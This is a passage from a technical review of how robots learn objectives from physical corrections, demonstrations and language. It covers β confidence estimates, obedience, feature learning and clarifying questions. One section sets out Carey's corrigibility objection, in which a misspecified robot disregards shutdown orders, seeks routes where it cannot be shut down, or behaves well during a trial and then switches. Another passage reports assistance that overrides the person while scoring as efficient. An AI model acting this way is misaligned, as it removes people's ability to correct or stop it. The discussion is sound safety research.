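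The rankings show that the models' judgments differ from people's, but not whether the models score behaviour too high or too low. The evidence that they score bad behaviour too high comes mainly from individual videos. Attempts at tool use may also be closer in quality, which would make them harder to rank. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models might do better.

To test their explanation, Tian and colleagues gave GVL examples of failures. Written descriptions of the failures barely helped. Adding videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing. Adding a score for each moment of the failed attempt raised it by about 10%, even on pouring and tool use. This supports the view that the models lacked data more than the ability to represent what people wanted. However, the example failures came from the same tasks used in the tests, so the gains don't show that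 GVL would recognise a kind of failure that nobody had recorded.

Tian and colleagues also consider whether the models make errors because they lack input such as touch, force or sound. They argue that missing input can't fully explain the errors, because people judged the same behaviour accurately without those signals.

Instead of collecting more failures, researchers could also have the reward model estimate its own uncertainty. Tian and colleagues argue that working out how often the model will rate bad behaviour as good is extremely hard if the data contain only good behaviour. Bobu and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem, because they needed recordings of unexplained pushes to interpret β̂.

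## How much weight poorly explained input should get

Since β can be wrong in both directions, a robot that receives a poorly explained push has to act without knowing what the push meant. It can yield while the person is pushing, change the rest of its current motion, or change its objective, which also affects later tasks. A low β is a much stronger reason against changing the objective than against yielding or changing the current motion.

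### Yielding, changing the motion and changing the objective

An arm under impedance control yields to a push regardless of the weights in its objective, and if yielding was a mistake, the mistake ends when the person lets go. A change to the current motion lasts until the cup reaches the table, while a change to the objective affects every later trip until someone notices and undoes it.

The three uses also depend on different facts about the push. A poorly explained push may be an accident, such as an elbow bumping the arm, or a deliberate correction of something the robot has no feature for. If it was deliberate, the robot should yield and probably keep to the new path for the rest of the trip. But it shouldn't change its weights, because they can't express the reason for the push.

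In the earlier example, a person pushed the cup three units away from their body and accidentally dragged it down by one. The robot could follow the deformed trajectory x_D for the rest of this trip and leave its weights unchanged. The cup would then pass three units farther from the person and one unit lower, which is close to what they wanted, even though the robot has no feature for distance from people. The next trip would start from the old plan. But the deformation only bends the path near the push, and the robot would have to check the bent path for collisions.

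Bobu and colleagues' method links the last two uses because the robot plans the rest of the motion from its weights. If the robot leaves the weights unchanged after an unexplained push, the arm returns to its original path. Keeping the weights unchanged protects later trips, but a person who wanted the cup farther away has to hold it there or push again.

Even yielding to a person is not always right. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

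### Five possible responses

Bobu and colleagues suggest several ways to use β once the robot has inferred it, and say that the choice depends on the setting. When a person and a robot are carrying something together, they suggest that the robot stop and ask. When a robot is doing a task near someone who only intervenes now and then, they suggest that it may discard the input and carry on. For their experiments with corrections, they used the scaled update from the section on physical corrections. Each response relies on different assumptions:

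| Response | What the robot does | When it works well |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the input | Keeps its objective and its plan | The plan is acceptable, and the threshold for β is well chosen |
| Scale the update | Changes its weights by part of the usual step | The recorded pushes used for calibration resemble the new ones |
| Stop and ask | Pauses until the person clarifies | Stopping is safe, and the person is able to answer |
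| Minimise expected cost | Averages over its hypotheses, according to its belief in each | What it would do without the input is acceptable |
| Weight each cost by β | Gives more say to hypotheses that explain the input better | At least one hypothesis explains the input well, and for the right reason |

In principle, a robot could treat both θ and β as hidden facts about the world and plan under that uncertainty. Bobu and colleagues point out that solving this problem exactly takes too much computation for large real-world tasks.

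#### Expected cost and the return to the prior

To minimise expected cost, the robot averages C_θ(x) over its belief about θ and picks the trajectory with the lowest average. Because the cost is a weighted sum of features, this is the same as planning with the average weights:

E[C_θ(x)] = E[θ]·Φ(x)

When the input is poorly explained, this can return the robot to its prior. If β is 0, the Boltzmann model gives each of N possible trajectories a probability of 1/N, whatever θ is. Bayes' rule then gives

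b′(θ) = (1/N) b(θ) / Σ (1/N) b(θ̄) = b(θ)

because the factor 1/N cancels and the prior probabilities already add up to one. So if the robot puts all its belief on β = 0 under every hypothesis, it ends up with the belief about θ that it started with. (This assumes that it began with the same belief about β for each hypothesis.)

That is safe only if the robot behaves safely under its prior. In the example with three trajectories, inferring β kept the robot from false certainty by bringing its belief in the table and laptop hypotheses back to almost exactly 50% each after five demonstrations of avoiding the person. Hugging the table and avoiding the laptop then each have an expected cost of about 0.5, while the demonstrated trajectory has an expected cost of 0.7. The demonstrations left the table hypothesis with a tiny advantage, which breaks the tie, so the robot hugs the table. If that route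 passes right beside the person, it is the worst of the three, with a true cost of 9, compared with 1 for the demonstrated route.

A designer can improve on this by choosing what the robot does when it has learned nothing, such as moving slowly or staying well away from people. Planning for the worst case would again lead the robot to avoid the person, but only because that route happens to be a compromise between the two hypotheses.

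The return to the prior can also erase good information. Suppose the person's first demonstration had stayed close to the table and raised the probability of the table hypothesis to 79%. Five demonstrations that avoid the person's body would then bring it back to 50%, because the robot fits a single β to all six. If the robot judged each demonstration separately and discarded only the last five, it would keep what it learned from the first.

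#### Weighting by β

Alternatively, the robot can minimise the expected value of βC_θ(x). Bobu and colleagues note that this makes it prioritise the parts of the task it is most certain about. Writing β̄_θ for the average value of β under hypothesis θ, the quantity is

E[βC_θ(x)] = Σ b(θ) β̄_θ C_θ(x)

This works sensibly if one hypothesis explains the input well and another doesn't. If no hypothesis explains it well, this can bring back the mistake that inferring β was meant to prevent. After the same five demonstrations, with β either 0 or 5, the average β is about 0.00028 for the table hypothesis and 0.0000022 for the laptop hypothesis. Both values are tiny, but a planner only compares trajectories, so only the ratio of the values matters, and the table hypothesis counts about 128 times as much as the laptop hypothesis.

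Those are the same odds the robot reached when β was fixed at 5, because pairs with β = 0 add nothing to the sum and only the pairs with β = 5 remain. If β can instead take the nine values from the 2020 demonstration study, the odds fall to about 1.6 to 1, because low positive values also contribute. A robot that weights by β should still check first whether every hypothesis has a low β, and do something else if so.

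### When an update is worth the risk

For changes to the objective, the robot has to decide how sure it should be that its features can explain a push. Suppose that learning from an explained push gains the person one unit and learning from an unexplained push costs them three, because they have to find and undo the mistake. If the push is explained with probability p, an update gains p − 3(1 − p) on average. This is positive only when p is above 0.75. In general, p has to exceed

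loss / (loss + gain)

The threshold would be 0.91 if a wrong update did ten times as much harm as a right one did good, and 0.5 if the harm and good were equal.

The probability p also depends on the prior probability that a push is explained. Suppose β̂ favours "unexplained" by 4 to 1. If the prior treats both kinds of push as equally likely, the probability that this one is explained is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20. If the prior is 90% explained, the odds in favour start at 9 to 1, the evidence reduces them to 9 to 4, and the probability is 9/13, or 0.69. A robot that needs 0.75 would reject the push in both cases, but one that needs 0.5 would learn from it only with the second prior.

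Bobu and colleagues gave both kinds of push an equal prior probability in 2018 and again in 2020. This amounts to expecting half of all corrections to be about something the robot can't represent. That share may be too high for a robot that has worked in the same kitchen for a year, and too low for one that has just arrived in a workshop. The recorded pushes show what β̂ looks like for each kind of push but not how often each kind occurs in a home, because the researchers chose which features people corrected and which to leave out of the robot's model.

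A robot could carry over its belief that it understands a person's corrections from one push to the next. If three pushes each gave 4 to 1 evidence against that belief, its probability would fall from 1/2 to 1/65, or about 1.5%. This makes sense if the person keeps trying to correct the same missing feature. But if they then correct the cup's height, which the robot does understand, the robot would start out nearly certain that it doesn't understand the correction.

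#### A threshold or a smaller step

With the threshold of 0.75, the robot makes either the full update or none, while the scaled update lets it take a partial step. Which is better depends on how the harm grows with the size of the step. If gains and losses are both proportional to step size, either a full step or no step will be at least as good as a partial one. If small errors do little harm and large ones do a lot, a partial step makes sense.

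For example, let the right step be 1 for an explained push and 0 for an unexplained one, and let the harm be the square of the error, counted three times as heavily for unexplained pushes. The step s that minimises the average of p(1 − s)² + 3(1 − p)s² is

s = p / (p + 3(1 − p))

This gives a step of 0.43 when p is 0.69 and 0.08 when p is 0.20. The published method uses the probability itself as the scale, so a designer cannot specify that learning the wrong thing is worse than failing to learn.

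Small steps also add up. If the robot takes a fifth of the usual step for each poorly explained push, five such pushes in the same direction change its weights as much as one well-explained push. A person who keeps wanting something the robot can't represent is likely to push in the same direction many times.

### Assuming that people are too careful or too careless

Many methods fix β, often at 1, which also determines how much weight poorly explained input gets. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found that overestimating β does much more damage than underestimating it.

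They explain this by considering a person who makes a mistake. If the person's choice is worse than the best one by c, its probability under the person's true objective is at most exp(−βc). With c = 0.6, that is at most 55% when the robot assumes β = 1, 5% when it assumes β = 5 and 0.0006% when it assumes β = 20. A robot that overestimates how well people choose therefore treats each mistake as very strong evidence against the right objective. But if the person chooses perfectly, the right objective remains among the best explanations however low the assumed β is.

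That last guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it holds even at β = 0, where the robot learns nothing. Underestimating β slows learning, which matters more when a robot receives two or three pushes than when it can collect hundreds of choices.

Ghosal and colleagues tested this in simulated grid worlds, where the reward depended on the colours of the squares. They estimated β by giving the simulated person four known rewards and observing five choices for each. When people's choices were very noisy, a robot that used this estimate had much lower regret than one that assumed β = 1. The estimate also helped overall when people were short-sighted or paid too much attention to the most extreme moments. It didn't help when they were overly optimistic about what would happen, because no single β described such people well across different rewards.

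They then ran a small study with seven people, who gave demonstrations through a deliberately slippery control interface and also compared pairs of trajectories. Estimating β from data improved learning from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The right β depends on the kind of input as well as the person, so a robot that uses one value for all input will give some of it the wrong weight.

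This error doesn't affect some robots. Milli and colleagues prove that the assumed β doesn't change what a robot does if it acts on the weights that make a person's orders most probable and those weights can have any length. A wrong β then changes only the length of the weights. The robots that Ghosal and colleagues tested instead averaged over a posterior, where β also determines how strongly new input counts relative to the prior.

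Ghosal and colleagues give good reasons to choose a low β when unsure about a person's skill, but in all their tests the robot could represent the true reward. When features are missing, a low β delays false certainty but doesn't prevent it, as the earlier example with 50 demonstrations showed.

### The case for obeying anyway

Caution about learning also has a risk, because a robot that discounts everything it can't explain may ignore people precisely when its objective is wrong. A push that fits none of its hypotheses could be the only sign that they leave out something the person wants.

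Milli and colleagues studied a related choice, in which a person orders an action at each step and the robot decides whether to obey. The person and the robot share a reward function, a weighted sum of features, but only the person knows the weights. The person usually orders a good action but sometimes makes mistakes, as in the Boltzmann model. (They define β the other way round, so a high value means noisy orders.) The robot treats each order as evidence about the weights. To keep the analysis simple, Milli and colleagues mostly assume actions don't affect later situations.

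Obedience here is the probability that the robot follows an order. The advantage of autonomy is how much more reward the robot gets, on average, than it would by always obeying. If the robot's model is right and the robot acts on the average weights under its belief, this advantage is never negative. Always obeying is optimal only if the person never makes mistakes. The more mistakes people make, the more the robot eventually gains by overruling them, although the robot takes longer to learn what they want.

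#### What missing features do to obedience

These results change when the robot lacks features. A robot that picks the best action under its estimated weights can follow an order only if some set of weights would make the ordered action the best. Suppose a robot can carry a cup low, high or in between, and its only feature is height. Any nonzero weight on height makes either the low route or the high route the best, never the middle one. If a person orders the middle route because it is the only one that keeps the cup away from their face, the robot will always overrule them.

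Milli and colleagues simulated this with ten possible actions and randomly generated features. A robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have and could leave people worse off than a robot that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with exactly the right ones. It still did better than a robot that always obeyed, and it eventually gained as much as possible. The researchers conclude that it is far better to give a robot too many features than too few.

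They also propose a test for missing features. The robot first obeys for a fixed number of rounds. Then, for each order, it finds the weights that best explain that order alone and compares the action it would have chosen with those weights to the one it was ordered to take. If the robot has the right features, the two actions should nearly always match. If they often differ, the robot keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise, it starts acting on its own estimate.

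Suppose, for example, that height was the robot's only feature and it had ten routes at different heights. It could agree only with orders for the highest or lowest route. If people's orders had nothing to do with height, it would agree with about 20% of them and so keep obeying. In the simulations, a robot that obeyed the first ten orders and then applied the test did better than an ordinary learning robot when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

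This test resembles checking whether any θ explains a push, but the response is the opposite. Milli and colleagues' robot follows orders it can't explain, whereas Bobu and colleagues' robot may carry on as before after a push it can't explain. The two policies conflict less than they seem to, because an order concerns what the robot should do now, while a weight change also affects what it does later. A robot could go where the person pushes it without drawing conclusions about their objective. The policies conflict mainly over the rest of the current trip, when the published method for corrections sends the arm back to its old path.

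The obedience results should also be treated with caution. The simulated orders were complete actions that the robot could carry out exactly, while a push only suggests a direction. The test also shares a weakness with β, since a robot with few features can fail to explain the orders of someone who is merely careless. The robot would then always obey that person, even though it had the most reason to question their orders.

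### Carey's objection

The argument for letting robots judge when to obey relies on their uncertainty about what people want. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and a robot share a reward that only the person knows, so the robot has a reason to listen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this idea to show that an uncertain robot can have an incentive to let a person switch it off. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argued that this incentive disappears if the robot's model of the reward is wrong.

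In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. A correctly programmed robot will follow the person's order, because it can infer from the order which case it is in.

But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. It then expects either 2 or 54, both more than 1. Orders only affect its belief about θ, so it takes the risky action whatever the person orders. The error makes the person lose 50 in 5% of games, so their average result is about −1 even if they always give the right order.

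Letting the person order a shutdown doesn't help, because the robot uses the same faulty reward to decide whether to comply. If the robot is built so that it must comply, the person can order the safe action and then shut the robot down if it takes the risky one, which raises the average result to 0.9. But if the robot can find a route where the person can't order a shutdown, it may take that route, and the losses return.

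Carey also considered rewarding the robot for shutting down. With a large reward, even a correctly programmed robot shuts down whenever it can, which is safe but useless. If the reward equals what the robot would otherwise have expected, the robot accepts shutdown when avoiding it would leave the robot slightly worse off, but avoids shutdown when doing so would leave it slightly better off.

Milli and colleagues' test for missing features doesn't solve this problem. Carey describes a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. It watches a person repeatedly choose the good action and correctly predicts every choice. Once the trial period ends, it starts taking the bad one. This is a case of false confidence, because the robot's model leaves out the difference between the two actions.

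#### Replies

The conclusion depends partly on the numbers. If the faulty robot lost 28 instead of 50, the average result in the first game would be slightly positive. Carey's example shows that an uncertain robot can ignore a shutdown order, but not how often real robots would.

Carey agrees that the earlier theorems hold if the robot's prior and reward model are right, but disagrees with Milli and colleagues about how reassuring that is. Milli and colleagues see a robot that can overrule mistaken orders as a long-term goal, and they recommend that robots lean towards obedience until their models are better. Carey answers that a shutdown button is for cases where everything else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being right. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the debate as being over whether overruling orders is a feature or a bug.

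Later work has mostly developed this objection. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the forum LessWrong, connects it to the worry that a robot has no reason to defer once it has learned all it can. A robot that is certain someone loves vanilla ice cream may not revise that belief when the person asks for chocolate. As the earlier examples showed, a misspecified robot can become this certain through ordinary Bayesian updating. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a more general impossibility result for agents that simply maximise expected reward under their beliefs. The result covers cases where the agent assigns slightly positive reward to states that people consider catastrophic.

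Carey proposes a small shutdown module that is simple enough for people to verify, overrides the rest of the system, and gives the robot no incentive to remove or avoid it. Carey thinks it is feasible to describe such a system within cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, so the objection doesn't rule out learning from people. For a robot arm, a switch that cuts the power comes close to such a module. Impedance control has some of the same advantage, because the arm yields to a push regardless of its weights.

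### Giving control back

When a person steers a robot continuously, the robot can help less when its confidence is low, as in the method by Zurek and colleagues. It can also use the scaled update, because helping less affects only the current movement, while the scaled update affects what the robot learns about the objective.

Zurek and colleagues compared their method with a common alternative, in which the robot takes more control as the arm nears the goal the robot has predicted. In both of their tests with a task unknown to the robot, the person's path passed near a goal it knew. The alternative method pulled the arm towards that goal, and the person had to work against it. When people wanted to pour from a cup, they sometimes could not. The arm's motion still scored as more efficient because the robot moved smoothly towards the wrong place, so a robot can score well on smooth motion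 while overriding the person.

Giving control back avoids this harm but doesn't make the task easier. With every method, participants gave the robot low ratings for understanding and usefulness on unknown tasks until it had learned them.

Low confidence in the person's goal is only one reason to help less. Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026), in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, point out that a robot may know exactly what someone wants and still be bad at doing it. In their system, one model infers which of five instructions the person is trying to carry out, and another generates the robot's movements. To estimate how capable the robot is, the system samples four possible movements and checks how much they differ and how jerky they are. The robot's share of control is

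σ(5(confidence in the goal × confidence in its ability − 0.4) − disagreement)

where σ is a smooth curve from 0 to 1, and disagreement runs from 0, when the person and the robot are steering the same way, to 1, when they are steering in opposite directions. If the robot is 90% confident about the goal but has a capability score of only 0.2, its share is 25%. Without the capability score, it would have been 92%.

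Twelve people used a small six-jointed arm to move and stack objects, with and without this help:

| Method | Tasks completed | Tasks completed with unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in goal and ability | 92% | 83% |
| No help | 83% | 71% |
| Confidence in goal only | 44% | 25% |

Help based only on confidence in the goal was much worse than no help. Everyone tried the arm without help first, so practice may explain part of the full method's 9-point advantage over no help. Practice can't explain the poor results with goal-only help, since people had practised before that too.

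The study doesn't show what would happen if someone wanted a sixth task. Du and colleagues measure confidence in the goal as a probability over the five listed instructions, so the probabilities add up to one even if none is right. The disagreement term protects against this only partly. If both confidence values are 0.95, the robot's share is 92% when it agrees with the person and still 82% when they steer in opposite directions.

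Other recent systems use more of the robot's belief about the person's goal or change the list of possible goals. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) bases assistance on the whole distribution over goals instead of the most probable goal. This helps when several known goals are plausible, but it can't reveal a missing one. *GUIDER* (2026) produces a distribution over the ways the robot could grasp the objects in front of it, which other systems can use to decide how much to help. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), the robot first works out which goals are likely in the current scene and then infers which of them the person has. The paper calls the choice of candidate goals critical because the robot must infer the person's true goal before it can help.

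## Asking the person and adding the missing feature

Discounting a push can keep a robot from learning something wrong, but the robot still doesn't know what the person meant. To find out, it has to stop and ask. If it is missing a feature, it should ask for information from which it can build one. If it has the feature but doesn't know its weight (underspecification), it only needs more evidence about that feature.

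### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, or FERL, Bobu and colleagues use a low β as the signal to ask for help:

1. The person pushes the robot, and the robot estimates β. If β is at or above the threshold ε, the robot updates its weights as usual.
2. If β is below ε, the robot asks the person for a set of short movements called feature traces.
3. The robot trains a neural network on the traces and adds the network to its list of features, with a weight of zero.
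4. It then returns to the original push, updates its weights from it, and replans.

A feature trace starts where the missing feature is high and ends where it is low. To teach the robot about the laptop, the person places the arm directly above the laptop, then moves it away until they are comfortable with the distance. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights. A trace doesn't have to be a good way of doing the task, so it can include positions that would never appear in a sensible demonstration.

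Step 4 lets the robot learn from a push it could not interpret at the time. With the earlier (3, −1) push, for example, a new feature for closeness to the person would change by three and height by only one. Under the one-at-a-time rule, the robot would raise the weight on closeness and ignore the accidental drop.

#### How the network learns from traces

The network takes the robot's state s, such as the positions of its joints and of nearby objects, and returns a number φ(s) between 0 and 1. People find it hard to supply such numbers directly, so training relies on comparisons. For any two states on a trace, the earlier one should have the higher value. Because hands wobble, the method treats this order as likely but not certain:

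P(s ranks above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

For each such pair, the training loss is −log P(s ranks above s′), which falls as the network gives the earlier state a higher value than the later one.

This isn't enough by itself. If one trace fell from 0.9 to 0.5 and another from 0.4 to 0.1, both would be in the right order, even though both started directly above the laptop. The loss therefore also compares the starts of different traces with each other, and likewise the ends:

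−½ log P(s ranks above s′) − ½ log P(s′ ranks above s)

This is smallest when the two values are equal. It comes to 0.69 if they are equal and 0.81 if they differ by 1.

A few traces produce a lot of training data. The traces in the main experiments had 39 states on average, and a trace of that length contains 741 pairs. Ten such traces give 7,410 ordered pairs, plus 90 pairs of starts or ends. Bobu and colleagues gave the start and end pairs extra weight during training because there are far fewer of them.

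#### What the experiments showed

An expert first taught a real seven-jointed arm six features, including distance from a laptop and closeness to a person. The learned features generally improved with more traces and carried over to parts of the workspace far from those traces. The network learned only the general shape of the hardest feature, which discouraged passing between two objects.

The researchers then compared FERL with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. In each of three tasks, the robot lacked one feature that mattered. The researchers chose informative demonstrations, which contained more recorded states than the traces. FERL's reward was still closer to the true one at every amount of data tested. Its error fell as the expert supplied more traces, while the other method's error showed no such trend. FERL's planned trajectories also scored better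 under the true reward.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds later taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a cursor, because the pandemic prevented a study with the physical robot. Their features were somewhat worse than an expert's but far better than an untrained network's. Rewards built on their features were more accurate than those the comparison method learned from expert demonstrations on the physical robot.

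This is good evidence that people can teach a feature once they know which one to teach. The researchers described each feature to participants and showed them a picture of it, and experts supplied the corrections that set its weight. In a home, the person would have to work out what the robot was missing, and they might not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. The experiments also did not measure how often the β trigger was right. After a false alarm, the robot would ask for ten traces of a feature it may already have. If it was wrongly confident in its existing features, it wouldn't ask at all.

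The network can also learn the wrong feature from good traces. When it received both positions and orientations as input, it learned accidental correlations between them, so the researchers trained it on one or the other. A rule that chose between the two automatically was right about 85% of the time.

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, a longer version of the work, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) let people teach every feature from scratch before giving demonstrations that combined them. This usually worked better than learning the reward all at once, but the results were less clear when novices had taught the features. The researchers also point out that any finite list of features leaves out some possible rewards, even if a neural network combines the features.

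### Changing the scene instead of the motion

During a feature trace, the arm moves relative to everything in the room, so no network in the earlier test by Ngui and colleagues could learn from traces alone that the laptop mattered and the neighbouring cup didn't.

Their method, FERRET, published in October 2026, adds another way to teach. The robot's motion stays fixed, and the person moves objects until that motion becomes acceptable. For example, suppose the arm passes directly over a laptop, with a cup 10 cm to one side:

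| | Distance to laptop | Distance to cup | Arm's motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 cm | 10 cm | Original |
| The person moves the arm 30 cm, away from the cup | 30 cm | 40 cm | Changed |
| The person moves the laptop 30 cm instead | 30 cm | 10 cm | Original |

The cup, the laptop or the new motion could explain why the person moved the robot's arm, but if the person moves the laptop instead, nothing else changes.

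The robot also needs a model that can use this information. FERRET's relational model describes each object by its position relative to the gripper, its type, and properties such as whether it is open or fragile. Moving the laptop to the left therefore changes its description in the same way as moving the gripper to the right. The model scores each object separately, then combines the scores so that the highest ones count most. In the ambiguous scene, this model learned a feature close to the true one from scene edits. Two versions of a graph network, which can also represent relations between objects, learned to avoid too wide an area. FERL's network could not connect the feature to the laptop.

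The graph networks did better in the test where the laptop mattered only while the robot carried an open cup. After training on extra traces that showed no preference when the cup was closed, their error for the closed cup was close to zero. A different model handled scene edits best, so a designer would have to choose between them without knowing what the person will want.

Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and left a user study for future work, so their tests show that scene edits contain useful information. They don't show that people would think to move the laptop or make clean edits. Ngui and colleagues also specified the object types and properties by hand. If someone cares about a property that isn't on that list, moving objects won't add it.

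### Asking a language model for the feature

Traces and scene edits both take effort. A language model may be able to guess the missing feature because it has learned what people commonly care about. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a version of this idea called ALGAE.

The robot gives the language model a person's demonstration, the best trajectory under the robot's current reward, and a description of the task and scene. The robot also lists its existing features and asks for one more that explains why the demonstration was better. The language model then writes code to compute that feature, and the robot learns new weights from the demonstrations.

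#### When the first proposal is incomplete

Suppose a person wants the cup kept upright and away from the laptop, and the robot has no feature for either. If the language model proposes only distance from the laptop, the robot's next trajectory goes around the laptop but still tilts the cup. The tilt is now easier to see when this trajectory is compared with the demonstration, so the robot asks again. Peng and colleagues tested a simulated arm with these two features missing, and its reward improved with each round.

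The robot needs a rule for when to stop asking. In the simulations, it stopped when its trajectory was close enough to the demonstration, as measured by the true features. A real robot can't use this test because the true features are what it is trying to learn. Peng and colleagues say the ideal test would be a person's judgement of whether the robot is behaving as that person wants, but they didn't try this.

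They also tested how well a single recovered feature worked after the relevant object moved. A score of 1 means the best possible trajectory, and 0 the worst:

| Missing feature | ALGAE | Language model writes the whole reward | Random trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Height above the table | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Cup angle | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
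| Distance from the person | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

ALGAE worked very well for the laptop. It did no better than asking a language model for the whole reward when the missing feature was distance from the person, which Bobu and colleagues had also left out to test confidence estimates. These results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models might do better. But Peng and colleagues point out that the method works only when the language model's predictions match what the person wants. Someone with an unusual preference may need to explain it.

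#### When the feature list itself needs editing

ALGAE only adds features, so a wrong proposal stays on the list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (FLEX, 2026) lets the robot edit its list after a spoken or written correction. In the paper's example, someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" and the robot adds a laptop feature, broadens it to cover other electronics, and removes a feature for avoiding a bowl.

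Before adding a feature, the language model checks whether the existing features already capture the correction. The β check serves the same purpose and works even when the person pushes the robot silently, but it can only show that the existing features explain the push poorly, not why. The language model's check requires the person to say something, but their words may also identify what is missing.

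In a simple navigation test, ALGAE scored 1.00 when the robot only needed a new feature, but 0.59 when it needed to broaden one it already had. FLEX can make both changes, and it achieved higher rewards overall than methods that could make only one. Removing features is riskier, because the person who mentions the laptop may also care about the bowl but have no complaint about it today. If the robot deletes the bowl feature, it may no longer be able to represent what they want.

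### Clarifying a feature the robot already has

Now suppose the robot does measure distance from the laptop, but can't tell whether a person doesn't care about that distance or was just concentrating on keeping the cup upright. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, published in May 2026, Merker and colleagues have the robot ask the person.

#### A separate β for each feature

The method's separate β for each feature enters the Boltzmann model like this:

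P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(−(β₁θ₁Φ₁(x) + β₂θ₂Φ₂(x) + …))

A low β for the laptop means that the demonstrations contain little information about its weight in the objective, whereas a low β in the confidence estimate casts doubt on a whole hypothesis.

The robot needs a baseline to judge which features vary enough to get a low β. Say the cup passes 10, 25 and 40 cm from the laptop in three demonstrations, while its tilt is 1, 1 and 2 degrees. The sample variances are 225 for distance and 0.33 for tilt, but the robot can't compare them directly because they have different units. Merker and colleagues therefore simulate demonstrators who either control or ignore each feature, and record the resulting variances. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to find the set of neglected features that best explains the variances in the actual demonstrations.

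This signal can be misleading. If the laptop was in another room during every demonstration, a feature measuring how far the cup intrudes into the space around the laptop would always be zero. Its variance would also be zero, which would look like careful control even though the robot had learned nothing about the feature's weight.

A robot with four features has 16 possible sets of neglected features, and a robot with eight has 256. To keep the list short, a language model first removes features that a typical person would not consider necessary. In simulation, this helped the robot ignore distractions such as an apple and a fork. But the model could also remove something that matters only to this person, such as the letter whose ink is still wet, before the robot can ask about it.

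The robot then names the neglected feature and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. When it learns from both sets, it gives the laptop a low β in the original demonstrations and a high β in the new ones, and does the reverse for the other features. Each set therefore mostly determines the weights of the features the person was attending to.

#### Did naming the feature help?

In the study with the Franka arm, the 12 participants gave demonstrations under three conditions. In one, the robot asked for demonstrations without explanation. In another, it first showed how it would do the task. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers measured how the new demonstrations changed the reward, on a scale where 1 is the full range between the worst and best trajectories:

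| Before asking, the robot | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Gave no explanation | −0.018 |
| Showed its planned motion | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 |

The difference was statistically significant but small, and most of it came from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. Only the third condition used separate values of β for the old and new demonstrations. Without separate values, the reward changed by −0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When the researchers used those values in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

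The explanation is still useful because it gives the robot a reason to use those weights. A robot that has asked someone to focus on the laptop can reasonably assume that they did. Participants mostly said they had emphasised the named feature, and their demonstrations varied more in the other features, as expected if they were paying less attention to them. After watching the robot's planned motion, people often misidentified what it had failed to learn.

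Naming a feature doesn't tell people what to do about it, though. When the robot said it was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some participants showed it a safe working distance, while others moved the arm as far away as possible. As a result, some participants gave demonstrations that passed closer to the laptop than the ones they gave without an explanation.

#### Asking for a choice

A person who struggled to demonstrate something may struggle again when the robot asks for more demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker and colleagues, October 2026), the robot instead shows the person two trajectories and asks which one they prefer.

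The robot first adjusts its belief about the weights by keeping what it learned about the features people demonstrated well, discarding what it learned about the neglected ones, and assuming irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then looks for the pair of trajectories whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty the most. Most of the uncertainty now concerns the neglected features, so the two trajectories tend to differ in those.

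In simulation, this gave 13.0% more reward than standard preference learning after five questions and 11.3% more after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of scenes and neglected features. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a scene with two neglected features.

The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on. It then sets β to zero for the other features, which assumes that only this one influenced the person's answer. This helped at first, but in simulations with one neglected feature, the reward began to fall as the robot asked more questions. For instance, the answers showed how much the person cared about the laptop, but not how to weigh it against the cup's angle.

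Twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two tasks. Adjusting the belief and naming the feature both improved the learned reward, and using them together worked best. People also found the questions easier when the robot named the feature, though some disliked focusing on one thing when they wanted to balance several. Participants rated the physical effort at 3.8 out of 100 on average, compared with 31.7 in the earlier study, where a different group moved the arm by hand.

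In the study, the robot received the correct list of neglected features, but in simulation it sometimes mistook a feature people had demonstrated well for a neglected one. It then discarded good information and performed worse until people's answers replaced that information.

#### Using an instruction to find what matters

People can also give the robot a hint before it asks anything. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines demonstrations with instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". The robot describes each moment with 19 numbers, including the gripper's position and orientation and the positions of the laptop and the person. For each instruction, a language model marks which of these numbers matter.

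The robot could simply delete the others, but the language model sometimes marks the wrong ones. Instead, the training procedure adds random noise to each supposedly irrelevant number and penalises the robot if its reward changes:

training loss = misfit to the demonstrations + λ × change in reward caused by the noise

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The robot can still use a wrongly excluded number if the demonstrations provide strong enough evidence for it. When a language model did the marking, the penalty worked better than deleting the excluded numbers.

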